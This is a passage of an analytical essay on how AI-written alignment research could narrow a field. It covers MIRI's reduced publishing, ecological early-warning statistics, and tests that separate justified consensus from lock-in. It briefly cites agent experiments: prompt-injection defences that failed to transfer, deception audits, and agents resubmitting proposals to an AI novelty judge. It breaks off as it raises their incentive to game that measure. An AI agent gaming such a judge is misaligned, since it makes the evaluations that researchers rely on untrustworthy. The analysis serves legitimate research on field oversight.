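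MIRI's history shows that a research group can publish less for several reasons. From 2014, one of its main priorities was Agent Foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner embedded in the world would think and act. In 2017 it added projects that involved building software to test theoretical ideas. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares announced that the organization would keep most new results private by default. The reasons included a fear that insights about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and a finding that researchers thought more freely in private.

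Someone who applied Solow's test to MIRI's publications after 2018 might well have concluded that the school was dying, even though its researchers were enthusiastic about their new work. Secrecy could still weaken a school. Soares expected it to make researchers, funding and outside feedback harder to attract.

Two years later, Soares wrote that the 2017 research push had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI quoted this verdict in January 2024 when explaining why policy and communications would now probably take priority over research. The verdict is somewhat credible because it came from people who had wanted the work to succeed. But MIRI had kept the technical details private, so outsiders could do little to check it.

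In June, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave to work independently. It praised the team's "stellar work" but said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. That judgment is about timing and doesn't imply that the approach was wrong. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) reports that Abram Demski, a member of the team, had been unemployed for over a month, had not yet secured funding, and had spent much of the year on the decision process and then on applications.

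Within six years, MIRI's researchers had several reasons to publish less, including secrecy, disappointment with one program, doubts about timing and the loss of their jobs. None of these involved a public result that refuted Agent Foundations. AI-written research can't have caused them either, since agents weren't yet doing alignment research on any scale. A future decline in theory papers might have equally ordinary causes.

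The theorists also remained active. ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, drew about 120 people in 2024, and Iliad planned its third meeting, for more than 100, in 2026. Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* advertised a smaller meeting for about 35. In June 2026, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that Resolution, then called Sequent, had been founded to pursue neglected research bets.

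### Rejection, and the expectation of it

If a school is missing from published papers, reviewers may have rejected its work. Counting submissions avoids this problem at first, but authors who keep getting rejected will probably stop submitting, and others may never try. Soares wrote in 2018 that no venue in AI seemed suitable for a paper whose main result was that its authors had become less confused about something. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new venue for theoretical and conceptual work, say that some foundational research isn't the kind that machine learning conferences are likely to accept, for instance because it doesn't improve a benchmark score, and that some kinds of alignment work lack suitable reviewers.

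This is evidence that theorists expect rejection, but neither Soares nor the journal's founders give acceptance rates by type of paper. It is therefore unclear how often conferences actually reject such work.

A high rejection rate wouldn't prove unfairness either. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel report that some academics find alignment work sloppy and ignorant of earlier research, while some alignment researchers find academia slow and unwilling to face the hard problems. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel see substantial truth in many of these criticisms. An analyst could test whether a school's papers were weak or merely unfamiliar by having both members of the school and outsiders review the rejected papers for errors, without telling them the original decision.

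### New venues and new names

A count from a single venue can be badly misleading about any school. The Alignment Journal, for example, rejects benchmark papers without review, as well as papers on training techniques that are supported mainly by their performance. Someone who looked only at this journal might conclude that the measurement school had vanished from alignment research.

The journal won't publish a paper that has appeared in the same form in another journal or conference, so its papers could be ones that would otherwise have gone to a conference. The *Proceedings of ILIAD* allows authors to publish elsewhere as well, so a count that combines venues could include the same paper twice. Specialist venues are also small, so a school can be absent by chance. The first issue of the *Proceedings* had nine papers, and a school that supplied a quarter of all such papers would be missing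 from a batch of nine about 8% of the time.

Even a thorough search can miss something that still exists. *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach* describes a snail that nobody had seen since 1997. Systematic surveys targeting it in 2005 and 2006 found none, but it turned up again in 2014. A theorist who works privately, or posts only on a forum, could be just as easy to overlook. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a large catalogue of the field's research, says that its compilers, despite their efforts, "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning things that people can already write papers about.

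When a group changes its name, as when Sequent became Resolution, a count by organization could record one group vanishing and another appearing. The work can also change while the name stays the same. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists "pragmatic interpretability", which uses lightweight tools on concrete safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a model completely. If this approach replaced attempts at complete reverse-engineering, a search for "interpretability" would show no change.

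For this reason, members of a school should label its work themselves. MIRI's 2018 projects involved writing a lot of code, so an outsider might have classified them as empirical, but Soares described them as tackling the same problems as Agent Foundations from new angles. Members have biases too, and might claim a popular paper or disown a poor one. Ecologists have a similar problem with doubtful sightings. *Inferring extinction in North American and Hawaiian birds* divides sightings into physical evidence, records that independent experts accept, and controversial reports, then weights them by reliability. An analyst could separate papers that everyone assigns to a school from those whose label is disputed, and check whether the school's apparent absence depends on how the disputed papers are labeled.

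### Work that agents never produce

If AI agents write most submissions, a school can almost vanish from the total because nobody asks agents to do its kind of research. The 1,601 methods from Chen and colleagues' agents were all attempts to improve a small model's behavior, because that was the assignment. The absence of proofs among them is not evidence about whether theory is useful or whether agents can do it. Asking the same agents for theoretical work would be a simple test of whether the assignment was the cause.

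Agents may soon produce many theory papers. The Alignment Journal describes Resolution as applying heavy automation to both theoretical and empirical research. The number of theory submissions could then stay high even after the last human theorist had left, so the record should show who chose the question, who can defend the result, and who or what wrote the paper.

### What the record needs

A list of submissions alone can't distinguish these causes. The table shows what else to look for.

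| Cause of silence | What a fuller record would show |
|---|---|
| Rejection | Submissions continue for a while, but most fail |
| Expected rejection | Members keep writing drafts and don't submit them |
| Another venue | The same authors' papers appear elsewhere |
| Change of name | The same people continue similar work under a new label |
| Secrecy | Staff and projects remain, but public drafts stop |
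| Loss of jobs or funding | Members leave or apply for grants before output falls |
| Refutation | Members stop after a specific result and cite it as the reason |
| AI agents don't produce such work | Human output holds steady, and AI-written papers contain none |

Causes can also combine. A group may lose its funding because its papers are repeatedly rejected, for example, and a count taken after its members have left would show only the departures. Dates help establish the order of events, so the record should include when authors started drafts, submitted or withdrew papers, and received decisions. It should also include when members left, where they went, and why papers were withdrawn, because an author may withdraw a paper after finding an error or to send it to a better venue.

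Papers that the Alignment Journal rejects should be easy to follow, because the journal makes manuscripts visible during review and requires a public preprint of almost every submission. Unsubmitted drafts are harder to track. Researchers may not want to share them, but they might still answer a question that Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel asked their readers: what keeps you from submitting your best ideas to a journal or conference, or from posting them on a forum? A yearly survey could ask the same people this question each time, including those who have left the field, since they are the most likely to know why a school stopped submitting.

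## Which indicators could give warning before lock-in is irreversible?

An indicator needs enough lead time, which is the time between its alarm and the point when lock-in becomes irreversible. A count of a school's papers, for example, may accurately record what happened to the school but come too late to help. Lead time depends on how soon the indicator moves and how long analysts need to distinguish that movement from chance. Nobody has measured these delays for the full loop of ratings and AI-written research, which doesn't exist yet. But ecologists and climate scientists have tried for about two decades to predict collapses from statistical warning signs, and their results suggest how often such warnings fail.

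### The order in which the indicators would move

The table gives rough estimates of how long each quantity would take to change if developers trained agents on a reward model that slightly favors one approach.

| What changes | Estimated delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Topics and methods of agents' studies | Days | Chen and colleagues' jailbreak teams narrowed within about 20 methods |
| Reference lists in AI-written papers | Days to weeks | They appear with the papers |
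| Reward-model scores | Days for new outputs, weeks to months for a probe set | Scores on a fixed probe set can't change until developers retrain the model |
| Reference lists in human-written papers | Six months to two years | People have to read the new work, do a study and write it up |
| Raters' independent scores | One to three years | Taste probably changes slowly, and panels meet only a few times a year |
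| Submissions from minority schools | One to five years | Grants, jobs and doctorates last for years |
| Citations received | Two to five years | Other papers have to appear first |

Only the first row draws on an experiment with alignment agents. The other delays are reasoned guesses from how long each step usually takes.

The order also assumes that the narrowing starts with the AI. If a funder stopped supporting a school of thought, that school's submissions might fall first, followed by its places on rating panels. The agents would change only after developers retrained them on the new panels' ratings.

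The earliest indicator isn't necessarily the most useful. A narrowing in the range of methods agents use can appear early, but agents can change methods quickly after a new prompt or benchmark result, so an analyst who raised an alarm each time would usually be wrong. A fall in submissions is harder to reverse but takes longer to detect.

How early an analyst could raise the alarm depends heavily on the size of the venue. The invented school starts with 20% of a field, loses a fifth of its odds each round and can't recover unaided once it falls below 10%. If each round lasts a year and the school's share of submissions follows the same path, it crosses the threshold during the fourth year. At a venue with 240 submissions a year, its expected count falls from 48 to 33 by year two. A school with an unchanged share would have a count that low only about 1% of the time, so an analyst could raise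 the alarm one to two years before the crossing.

At a venue with 60 submissions a year, the count would fall from 12 to about 8, and a count that low occurs by chance about one year in eight. The decline might well go unnoticed until the school was below the threshold. Waiting for its submissions to vanish would be much worse, because even at the larger venue the expected count would not fall below one until about year 19.

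### Why systems near a threshold recover slowly

Ecologists have looked for signs that a threshold is near while an ecosystem's average state still looks healthy. The main theory is critical slowing down. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) explain it in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* using systems with two stable states, such as a lake that can be clear or murky with algae. As the clear state loses stability, the lake takes longer to recover from small disturbances. In the theory, recovery time grows without limit as the lake approaches the threshold.

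The simplest model is

x(t+1) = φ·x(t) + noise

where x is the system's distance from its usual state and φ is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, describe 1 − φ as a return rate, the share that disappears in each step. Suppose a school normally supplies 20% of a field's work, and one bad year takes it down to 17%. If φ is 0.5, its expected share three years later is 19.6%. If φ is 0.9, it is still only 17.8%.

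Slow recovery also makes the system fluctuate more, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have died away. Each step multiplies the variance of x by φ² and adds the variance of the noise. The total settles where these balance:

variance of x = (variance of the noise) / (1 − φ²)

If the noise has a variance of 1, the variance of x is 1.33 when φ is 0.5 and 5.26 when φ is 0.9. The correlation between consecutive observations equals φ, so it rises too. Rising variance and rising autocorrelation are therefore the two standard warning signs.

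φ depends on how often someone measures. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, give the relation φ = e^(−αΔ), where α is the rate of recovery and Δ is the time between measurements. If φ is 0.9 for quarterly data, it is about 0.66 for yearly data from the same system. An analyst who switched from quarterly to yearly reports might mistake this drop for a sign that the field had become more resilient, so it is safer to compare values of α.

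Some models of human groups also slow down near a threshold. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, people repeatedly average their opinions with others that are close enough to their own. *Dynamical phase transitions in Hegselmann-Krause model of opinion dynamics and consensus* (2014) reports that opinions take longest to settle near the points where the number of final camps changes. In *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations* (2022), a model of alliances and conflict between countries recovered from a disturbance at a rate of 0.47 far from its threshold and 0.11 close to it. These results make slowing down plausible in a research field, but they don't show that it happens.

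### Rising variance over time, falling variety across works

The theory of critical slowing down usually predicts rising variance, while the proposed indicators of homogenization measure falling variety. Both can happen at once, since variance here means how much one number, such as a school's share of papers, fluctuates from year to year, and variety means how the papers in a single year are spread over topics, methods or schools.

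Suppose a very large field has two schools, and the smaller one's share of papers over six years is 20, 21, 20, 19, 21 and 19%. Ten years later, the figures are 11, 14, 13, 9, 8 and 11%. The field has become less varied, as the smaller school's average share has fallen from 20% to 11% and the entropy of papers over the two schools has fallen from 0.72 to 0.50 bits. The share has also become less steady, with its variance over time rising from 0.8 to 5.2 squared percentage points.

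Confusing the two could lead someone who had learned that variance rises before a collapse to feel reassured when reward-model scores bunched together. It could also cause a false alarm when a school's share became steadier, because an observer might treat any fall in variance as a warning.

In a smaller field, random variation in the counts could hide any rise in variance from slower recovery. With 240 papers a year, chance alone gives the school's share a variance of 6.7 squared percentage points when the share is 20%, but 4.1 when it is 11%. As the school shrinks, this drop works against that rise.

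Ecologists also expect variance between places to rise before a regime shift. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* notes this for samples from different stations at sea. The closest equivalent in research would be growing differences between laboratories or venues, as some give up on a school of thought and others don't. These differences too can grow while the field as a whole loses variety.

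Warning signals don't always change in the same direction either. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe systems that show critical speeding up, in which recovery gets faster and variance falls before a collapse. This can happen when a change in conditions shrinks the range of disturbances from which the system can recover. Without a model of how a field would lock in, an analyst should test for changes in both directions.

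### How often the warnings are wrong

In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings measured how often such warnings are false. They started with three records: a simulated population, water fleas in a laboratory tank, and an Antarctic ice core covering the start of a glaciation. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a threshold, then simulated 500 series from each model. They could then set a test to catch 90% of the series approaching a threshold and count how many stable series it also flagged.

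| Record | Observations | False alarms from rising variance | False alarms from comparing fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 93% | 0% |

On the last two records, rising variance did about as well as an alarm that went off at random 90% of the time. Comparing fitted models worked perfectly on the ice core, but the test was favorable because the simulated series came from the same equations that the method fitted. A research field is unlikely to follow those equations so closely.

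Even the best of the variance results would produce mostly false alarms if lock-in were rare. If ten of 100 fields were approaching lock-in, a test that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 49% of the rest would flag nine of those ten and about 44 of the other 90, so only about one alarm in six would be right.

Whether that is good enough depends on what people do in response. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that an action with no downside needs no warning, because people can take it anyway. Reserving a few panel places for minority schools takes little money or effort, so it might be worth doing without a warning. Funding a new institute would need better evidence. They also argue that nobody can judge a warning's skill unless it comes with a time limit, as in "this school will fall below 10% within two years." Without one, a warning that "the field is approaching lock-in" can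 never be proved wrong, because it could always come true later.

A stricter test gives fewer false alarms but less notice. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, a loose setting gave warnings up to 16 days ahead, with false positives above 50%. A stricter setting reduced false positives to about 10% but caught at most 65% of collapses. *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems* reports a similar trade-off for simulated cod stocks. Requiring signals in two consecutive years cut false positives to 7%. The test still detected up to 83% of recoveries, but the signals came later.

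Testing these methods on past collapses can also make them seem more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations in which nothing was deteriorating, then selected 266 that had collapsed by chance. In these, variance and autocorrelation were more likely to have risen beforehand than in the simulations as a whole. A chance collapse requires an unusual run of bad luck, and the start of that run looks like a warning. The prosecutor's fallacy is the courtroom error of treating evidence that would be unlikely if a suspect were innocent as proof that the suspect is probably guilty.

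A historian of science could make the same mistake by collecting fields that had narrowed and looking for earlier signs in their citations. A fair test would also include fields that looked similar at the time but stayed varied. Even in that test, fields that narrowed by chance would count as apparent successes for the warning sign, so comparisons where researchers choose in advance which groups to disturb are better.

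### Why twenty quarterly observations are too few

A monitoring program that measured a field every quarter would have 20 observations after five years. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest at least 30 to 50 observations for a single estimate of variance or autocorrelation. The first estimate would therefore take 7.5 to 12.5 years, and a trend requires more than one estimate.

The observations also become less informative as the threshold gets closer, because each one mostly repeats the last. By a standard approximation, 20 observations provide as much information about the variance as 12 independent ones when φ is 0.5, but only as much as two when φ is 0.9. With 20 observations and a true φ of 0.9, the usual estimate of φ is also almost 0.2 too low on average, which hides much of the slowing.

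Measuring a quantity more often helps only if it changes quickly enough. Daily samples of agents' work would give more than 1,800 observations in five years, but they would mainly describe the agents. If raters' standards take years to shift, daily measurements of those standards would mostly repeat the same result.

Critical slowing down can fail as a warning sign even with frequent data, as a study of honeybee colonies found. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) showed that slowing should precede collapse in standard models of a colony, but that detecting it reliably in simulations took longer and denser records than beekeepers usually have. Temperature records from real hives contained trends that looked like slowing, but these did little to separate the colonies that later collapsed from those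 that survived. A fall in average temperature was a slightly better predictor, though still a modest one. For a research field, the share of work from each school may similarly be more useful than the variance of that share.

A system can collapse before anyone has collected enough data to detect the warning signs. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* calculates how much data is needed for a major ocean current. With 50 years of data in each window, analysts could detect rising variance only after conditions had moved part of the way towards the threshold. Detecting rising autocorrelation at that point would take about 75 years of data. Closer to the threshold, the current would, on average, collapse by chance in less time than the window covers.

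Fast change makes this worse. In the simulations of *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, faster change generally weakened the warning signals because it brought extinction sooner and left shorter records, although it strengthened them when all the records were equally long. If AI agents reshape a field within three years, a quarterly program will have only twelve observations.

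### Changes that give no warning

Critical slowing down applies when conditions change slowly and gradually remove the state a system is in. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, list this as one of seven ways in which a system can tip, and say that the usual indicators often fail to give reliable forecasts. Several of the others could plausibly happen in research:

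- **Chance.** A school has three raters left, and two of them happen to retire in the same year.
- **A shock.** The only funder of a school closes.
- **Speed.** AI-written papers multiply tenfold in a year. The smaller schools could have adapted to the same growth over a decade, but not this quickly.
- **A long delay.** A school stops training students, but its members go on publishing for fifteen years, so the number of papers looks healthy until they retire.

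Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026), in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*, find that methods based on slowing down are uninformative when change is rapid. They propose measuring how far the system is from the boundary beyond which it would end up in another state. An analyst could do something similar by counting how many members a small school could lose and still survive. The school's papers would disappear only after a long delay, but the ages of its members and the number of its students would show the problem years earlier.

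Hastings and colleagues also warn against monitoring only the first system when one system drives another, because the second can tip while the first shows no sign of it. The human and AI parts of a research field influence each other, so they would be less separate than this, but monitoring only the AI agents could still miss a loss of human judges.

### Testing whether variety can return

Researchers could also disturb the system on purpose and time its recovery. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes call a fall in the measured recovery rate the most direct signal that a tipping point is near. They cite a laboratory experiment in which aquatic populations recovered more slowly from small disturbances as they approached collapse. They also cite satellite records in which vegetation that was recovering more slowly from drought was more likely to be lost permanently.

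Nobody appears to have run such a test on a research field, so the designs and durations below are proposals. A quick return to the previous state is a good sign in a clear lake, but in a field that has already narrowed, losing added variety quickly is a bad sign because it means the narrow state is stable. The tests therefore need to measure both how fast variety grows with support and how much remains after the support ends.

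**Restoring minority raters.** A funder could take 80 rating panels and give a random half of them two extra raters from a minority school of thought for a year. The newcomers' different tastes would change the panels' average scores at once, so that change would not count as recovery. The funder would instead measure the original raters' scores and the variety of proposals each panel receives in later rounds. The test would require the extra raters' time and would probably take one to two years.

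Comparing many panels gives this test much more statistical power than watching one field. Suppose the extra raters raise some measure of variety by two standard deviations of the usual variation between panels. One round after they leave, the gap between panels that had them and panels that didn't should be 1.0 standard deviations if half the gain remains, and 1.8 if nine-tenths does. With 40 panels in each group, the standard error is only about 0.22, so one round could distinguish these cases. The real uncertainty would be larger, because panels that read the same papers and rate the same agents aren't fully independent.

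**Retraining on archived ratings.** Developers could train a reward model on ratings from before the field narrowed, use it to train agents, and measure how much computation the agents need to regain their earlier variety. This might take days or weeks, so a laboratory could repeat it every year with the same archive. If the computation needed kept rising, the narrowing would be getting harder to reverse on the AI side of the loop. In Ho and colleagues' experiment, more training on official reviews largely restored a small model's variety, which suggests the AI side can recover if someone has kept suitable data. But old ratings don't cover new topics, and the test doesn't measure whether people can still judge what the agents produce.

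**Funding a dormant approach.** A funder could offer a few two-year posts in a neglected school of thought every few years. It would measure how many qualified people apply, how long they take to produce work that the school's surviving members consider competent, and how much each such researcher costs. Results would take at least two or three years. Money can also attract people who merely relabel their existing work, so members of the school would have to judge the work without knowing who had received the grants.

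Restoring the conditions that existed before a school declined may not revive it. In the model in *Explosive opinion spreading with polarization and depolarization via asymmetric perception* (2025), a population that has switched to a new opinion keeps it when conditions return to the point where it first switched, and goes back to the old opinion only once conditions pass a second threshold. A school that declined when it lost two places on each panel might need four to revive.

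Tests for lock-in should try interventions of several sizes, such as adding one, two or four raters, and look for the smallest one after which variety keeps growing without further help. This comes close to measuring lock-in itself, because if the smallest effective intervention grew from one year to the next, variety would be getting harder to restore.

### How much recovery time can tell

Recovery time has another advantage over variance, which rises both when recovery slows and when disturbances grow. If φ stays at 0.5 but the variance of the noise rises from 1 to 3.95, the system's variance rises to about 5.3, the same as if φ had risen to 0.9 and the noise had not changed. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* reports this pattern in stock markets, where variability rose before crashes without critical slowing down. A recovery test with a comparison group would distinguish the two causes,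 because larger random disturbances affect both groups and don't make the added variety last longer.

However, the parts of a research field may recover at very different speeds. Agents might regain their variety in a week of retraining, while replacing a generation of theorists takes ten years. *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) notes that early-warning methods assume that whatever slows down is visible in the quantity being measured. A laboratory that tested only its agents could report a fast recovery every year until nobody was left to rate their theoretical work. The field can recover only as fast as its slowest essential part, which is probably the supply of people.

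Fast recovery from small disturbances also doesn't prove that a field could survive a large one. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes distinguish a system's speed of recovery from the size of the disturbance it can absorb. A school with five members might recover within months when one of them takes a year off, but never recover if three leave. Tests on a few panels would reveal the school's quick recovery from the small loss, but not its inability to recover from the larger one.

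The tests can also disturb the other indicators. Du Plessis and colleagues note that interventions can feed back into a warning system. If a funder reserves a tenth of all panel places for a school, the school's share of places stops being evidence of its health. Analysts would need to leave some panels alone as a comparison for as long as the program runs.

Finally, the funding test matters most but is also the slowest. If a school will cross its threshold in four years and the test takes three, only one year is left to act on the result. The first tests should therefore be run while the field still looks varied, which would also show what normal recovery looks like. Even a late result may be useful, because Hastings and colleagues point out that ecosystems can take a long time to complete a shift, and that quick action can sometimes rescue one that has already passed its tipping point.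 The same may be true of a school that has fallen below its threshold but still has members.

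## How can an alarm tell homogenization from justified agreement?

A field should lose some variety as its researchers learn from evidence. Chemists gave up phlogiston and physicists gave up the aether, and an indicator of variety could have raised an alarm both times. If funders had responded by reserving panel places for believers in the aether, they would have protected a failed idea at the expense of better ones.

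The size of a drop in variety doesn't show whether the drop is harmful. In the simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues, variety fell most on the kinds of problem where moderate use of the AI adviser improved results, and less on those where results stagnated or got worse.

An alarm is a reason to investigate why people agree. Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that an outsider who can't check a theory directly may trust a consensus if shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. That is likely when the experts use the same standards of evidence, several kinds of evidence appear to agree, and the experts are socially diverse. The consensus doesn't have to be unanimous. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but the consensus that it does is still sound.

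Four tests apply similar ideas to a research field.

### Did the agreement follow a new result?

An analyst can date the narrowing, look for a result that came shortly before it, and ask people who changed their minds whether that result persuaded them. If agents all switched methods the same week a laboratory changed its standard prompt, new evidence probably didn't cause the switch.

But agreement can follow a result that is wrong. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. As Miller recounts, an influential 1954 paper had seemed to refute the rival theory, which blamed bacteria. Its author was prominent, most researchers thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies had little interest in a disease that one course of antibiotics could cure. In 1984 Barry Marshall swallowed the bacteria and then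 took antibiotics to try to overturn the consensus. An analyst applying this test in 1960 would probably have called the agreement justified. The analyst would have done better to ask whether anyone had confirmed the 1954 result by a different method.

In a busy field, a notable result will also come shortly before almost any change. If notable results arrive at random, one a month on average, there is an 86% chance that at least one appeared in the two months before any given date. Researchers should therefore write down in advance which results would change their minds.

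### Does a reference panel reach the same view?

Each year, a group of ordinary raters and a reference panel kept away from AI-produced research could score the same probe set. Suppose the ordinary raters' scores for theoretical work fall by one point relative to their scores for benchmark studies, while the panel's fall by only 0.2. The other 0.8 points would then have to come from something that affects only the ordinary raters, such as exposure to AI-written work.

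The panel might also disagree because it has missed evidence. If an agent makes a real discovery, panel members who never see AI-produced research won't know about it. Someone could give them a plain summary of the experiment and its numbers, without the agent's arguments. But whoever writes the summary has read the agent's work, which could influence which results they include.

Keeping raters unexposed to AI-produced research would be hard. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken rules on language models that they had explicitly accepted. Those rules covered a single round of reviewing, whereas a reference panel would have to avoid AI-produced research for years, and much of it may be unlabeled.

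Exposure makes this test too reassuring. If 22.5% of a reference panel had read AI-written work, the same share that admitted to breaking the ban in ICML's trial, a true gap of one point between the groups would appear as about 0.8. If the whole panel had absorbed the same ideas from colleagues, the gap would disappear, and the analyst would conclude that the agreement was justified.

Volunteers for such a panel may also be unusual. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, reviewers declare which policy they want to follow. People who prefer to work without AI may have different tastes from the start. Comparing changes in each group's scores corrects for a constant difference in taste, but not for a difference in how readily people change their minds.

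A short experiment would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could randomly assign raters to spend three months reading either AI-written or human-written proposals on the same questions, then have everyone score the probe set. This would measure how far AI-written work shifts people's standards, although it could miss effects that take years.

### How much agreement should we expect anyway?

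Raters can agree more often than their overall accuracy predicts, without influencing one another, because some items are easier to judge than others. Suppose two raters judge whether papers are sound, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of papers. Now suppose both are always right about the easy half of the papers, and each is independently right about 60% of the hard half. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, but they agree on 76% of papers. An analyst who ignored difficulty would see eight percentage points of excess agreement and might blame a shared bias.

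Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* how much the choice of baseline can matter. They analyzed 72 language models' answers to 14,042 exam questions. Compared with simple baselines, the models seemed to agree far more than independent ones would. Once they accounted for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

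Allowing for difficulty can also hide real similarity. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 57 models of three kinds to predict people's incomes. When they analyzed only the 40 models of one kind, the models didn't appear unusually alike, because the analysis attributed their shared errors to difficult cases. The similarity became visible when they added the other kinds for comparison. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

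A reference panel needs members from several schools of thought, because the shared taste of a single school would look like a property of the papers. The analyst also has to decide in advance which causes of agreement count as legitimate, because the scores alone don't determine that.

### Do the favored methods work on held-out problems?

If people agree on a method because it works, it should also work on problems that played no part in choosing it. For each of the ten faults in their study, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents. The agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark every time.

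This shows that the favorites were better than nothing, but agreement on them is justified only if they also beat the neglected alternatives. Further runs on sycophancy came closer to testing that. Agents that could use only supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the gap to a perfect score. Adding self-distillation raised this to 18.7%, and agents free to use any method reached 26.4%. The agents' preference for self-distillation on this fault therefore seems at least partly justified. But each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers didn't check these results on the hidden benchmark.

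The held-out problems also have to differ enough from the original ones. When a team of agents optimized for only one test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same fault, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. A field that had agreed on this method could have cited the 70.9% result in support, even though the method hardly transferred.

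A held-out test may also be too coarse to distinguish between decent methods. Chen and colleagues ran behavioral audits for deception, in which one model invents scenarios meant to provoke it and another grades the responses from 1 (safest) to 10. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. The difference between the two methods is within the margin of error, so these audits do not justify everyone adopting the winner.

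Fuzzy work may have no held-out problem to test against. A benchmark can't show whether researchers were right to stop looking for a theorem, and using one to decide would already favor the measurement school.

### Can supporters state the best case against their methods?

People who have weighed the alternatives should be able to explain why someone might prefer them. An analyst could ask supporters of the dominant approach to write the best case for a neglected one. Proponents of the neglected approach would then read these essays mixed with their colleagues' and guess which side wrote each. If they guess correctly only about half the time, the dominant approach's supporters understand the position they have rejected.

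Passing this test doesn't show that the supporters rejected the alternative for good reasons, since someone can know an argument and still dismiss it because it is unfashionable. Failing it doesn't prove homogenization either. Few physicists today could argue for the aether as well as physicists in 1910 could, because nobody needs to learn those arguments any more. The test is therefore most useful soon after a field narrows. Participants would have to write without AI, since a language model could probably produce a good essay for someone who didn't understand the argument. The judges must be members of the neglected school, so the test is no longer possible once the school has disappeared.

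### How often would an alarm be right?

These tests take time, so it matters how often an alarm would set them off for nothing. Suppose a field has five independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in any quarter. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

per quarter, and 64% over a year. If analysts act only when at least two indicators raise an alarm in the same quarter, the chance falls to 2.3% per quarter, or about 9% per year. This rule can still catch most real cases. If each indicator has an even chance of responding to real homogenization in a given quarter, at least two of the five will respond 81% of the time.

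As with the warning signs from ecology, most alarms would still be false if homogenization rarely began. Suppose it has a 5% chance of beginning in any year, the system detects 80% of cases, and 10% of other years produce a false alarm. In 1,000 such years, homogenization would begin in 50 and the system would detect 40 of those cases. The other 950 years would produce 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be correct. The absence of an alarm would be more informative, lowering the chance that homogenization had begun from 5% to about 1%.

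This calculation assumes that every false alarm comes from noise. Suppose that in another 50 of the 1,000 years, the field narrows because the evidence justifies it. Indicators of variety would respond just as strongly in those years, giving 40 more alarms, and noise in the remaining 900 years would give 90. Homogenization would then cause 40 of the 170 alarms, or 24%.

The four tests can help screen these alarms. If together they confirmed 80% of the real alarms and dismissed 80% of the false ones, 32 real and 26 false alarms would remain, so 55% of the remaining alarms would be right. But the tests would also dismiss eight real cases, in addition to the ten that the indicators missed.

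Real indicators aren't independent. A new version of a popular research agent could change topics, reference lists and reward-model scores in the same week, and rapid growth in submissions could disturb nearly every indicator. The table compares independent indicators with indicators correlated in two different ways, and each indicator's overall false-alarm rate is 5% in every column. In the middle column, a shared disturbance sets off all five indicators in 4% of quarters, and in each of the other quarters every indicator has about a 1% chance of its own false alarm.

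| False alarms in one quarter | Independent | Shared disturbance | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| At least two | 2.3% | 4.1% | 5% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 4% | 5% |

Correlation between indicators makes false alarms less frequent overall, but it also makes simultaneous alarms much weaker evidence. Five simultaneous false alarms would occur about once in three million quarters if the indicators were independent, but about once in 25 quarters with the shared disturbance. Analysts should therefore group indicators that depend on the same source, such as AI output, raters' judgments, or people's jobs and submissions, and count agreement between groups.

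### When the measure becomes a target

An indicator can become less reliable once people or agents have a reason to improve their scores on it. For example, in two extra runs, Chen and colleagues let agents train a model with a new method only if an AI judge rated the method above 60 out of 100 for surprise, meaning that researchers who knew the literature would be unlikely to think of it. Agents could resubmit rejected proposals as often as they liked.

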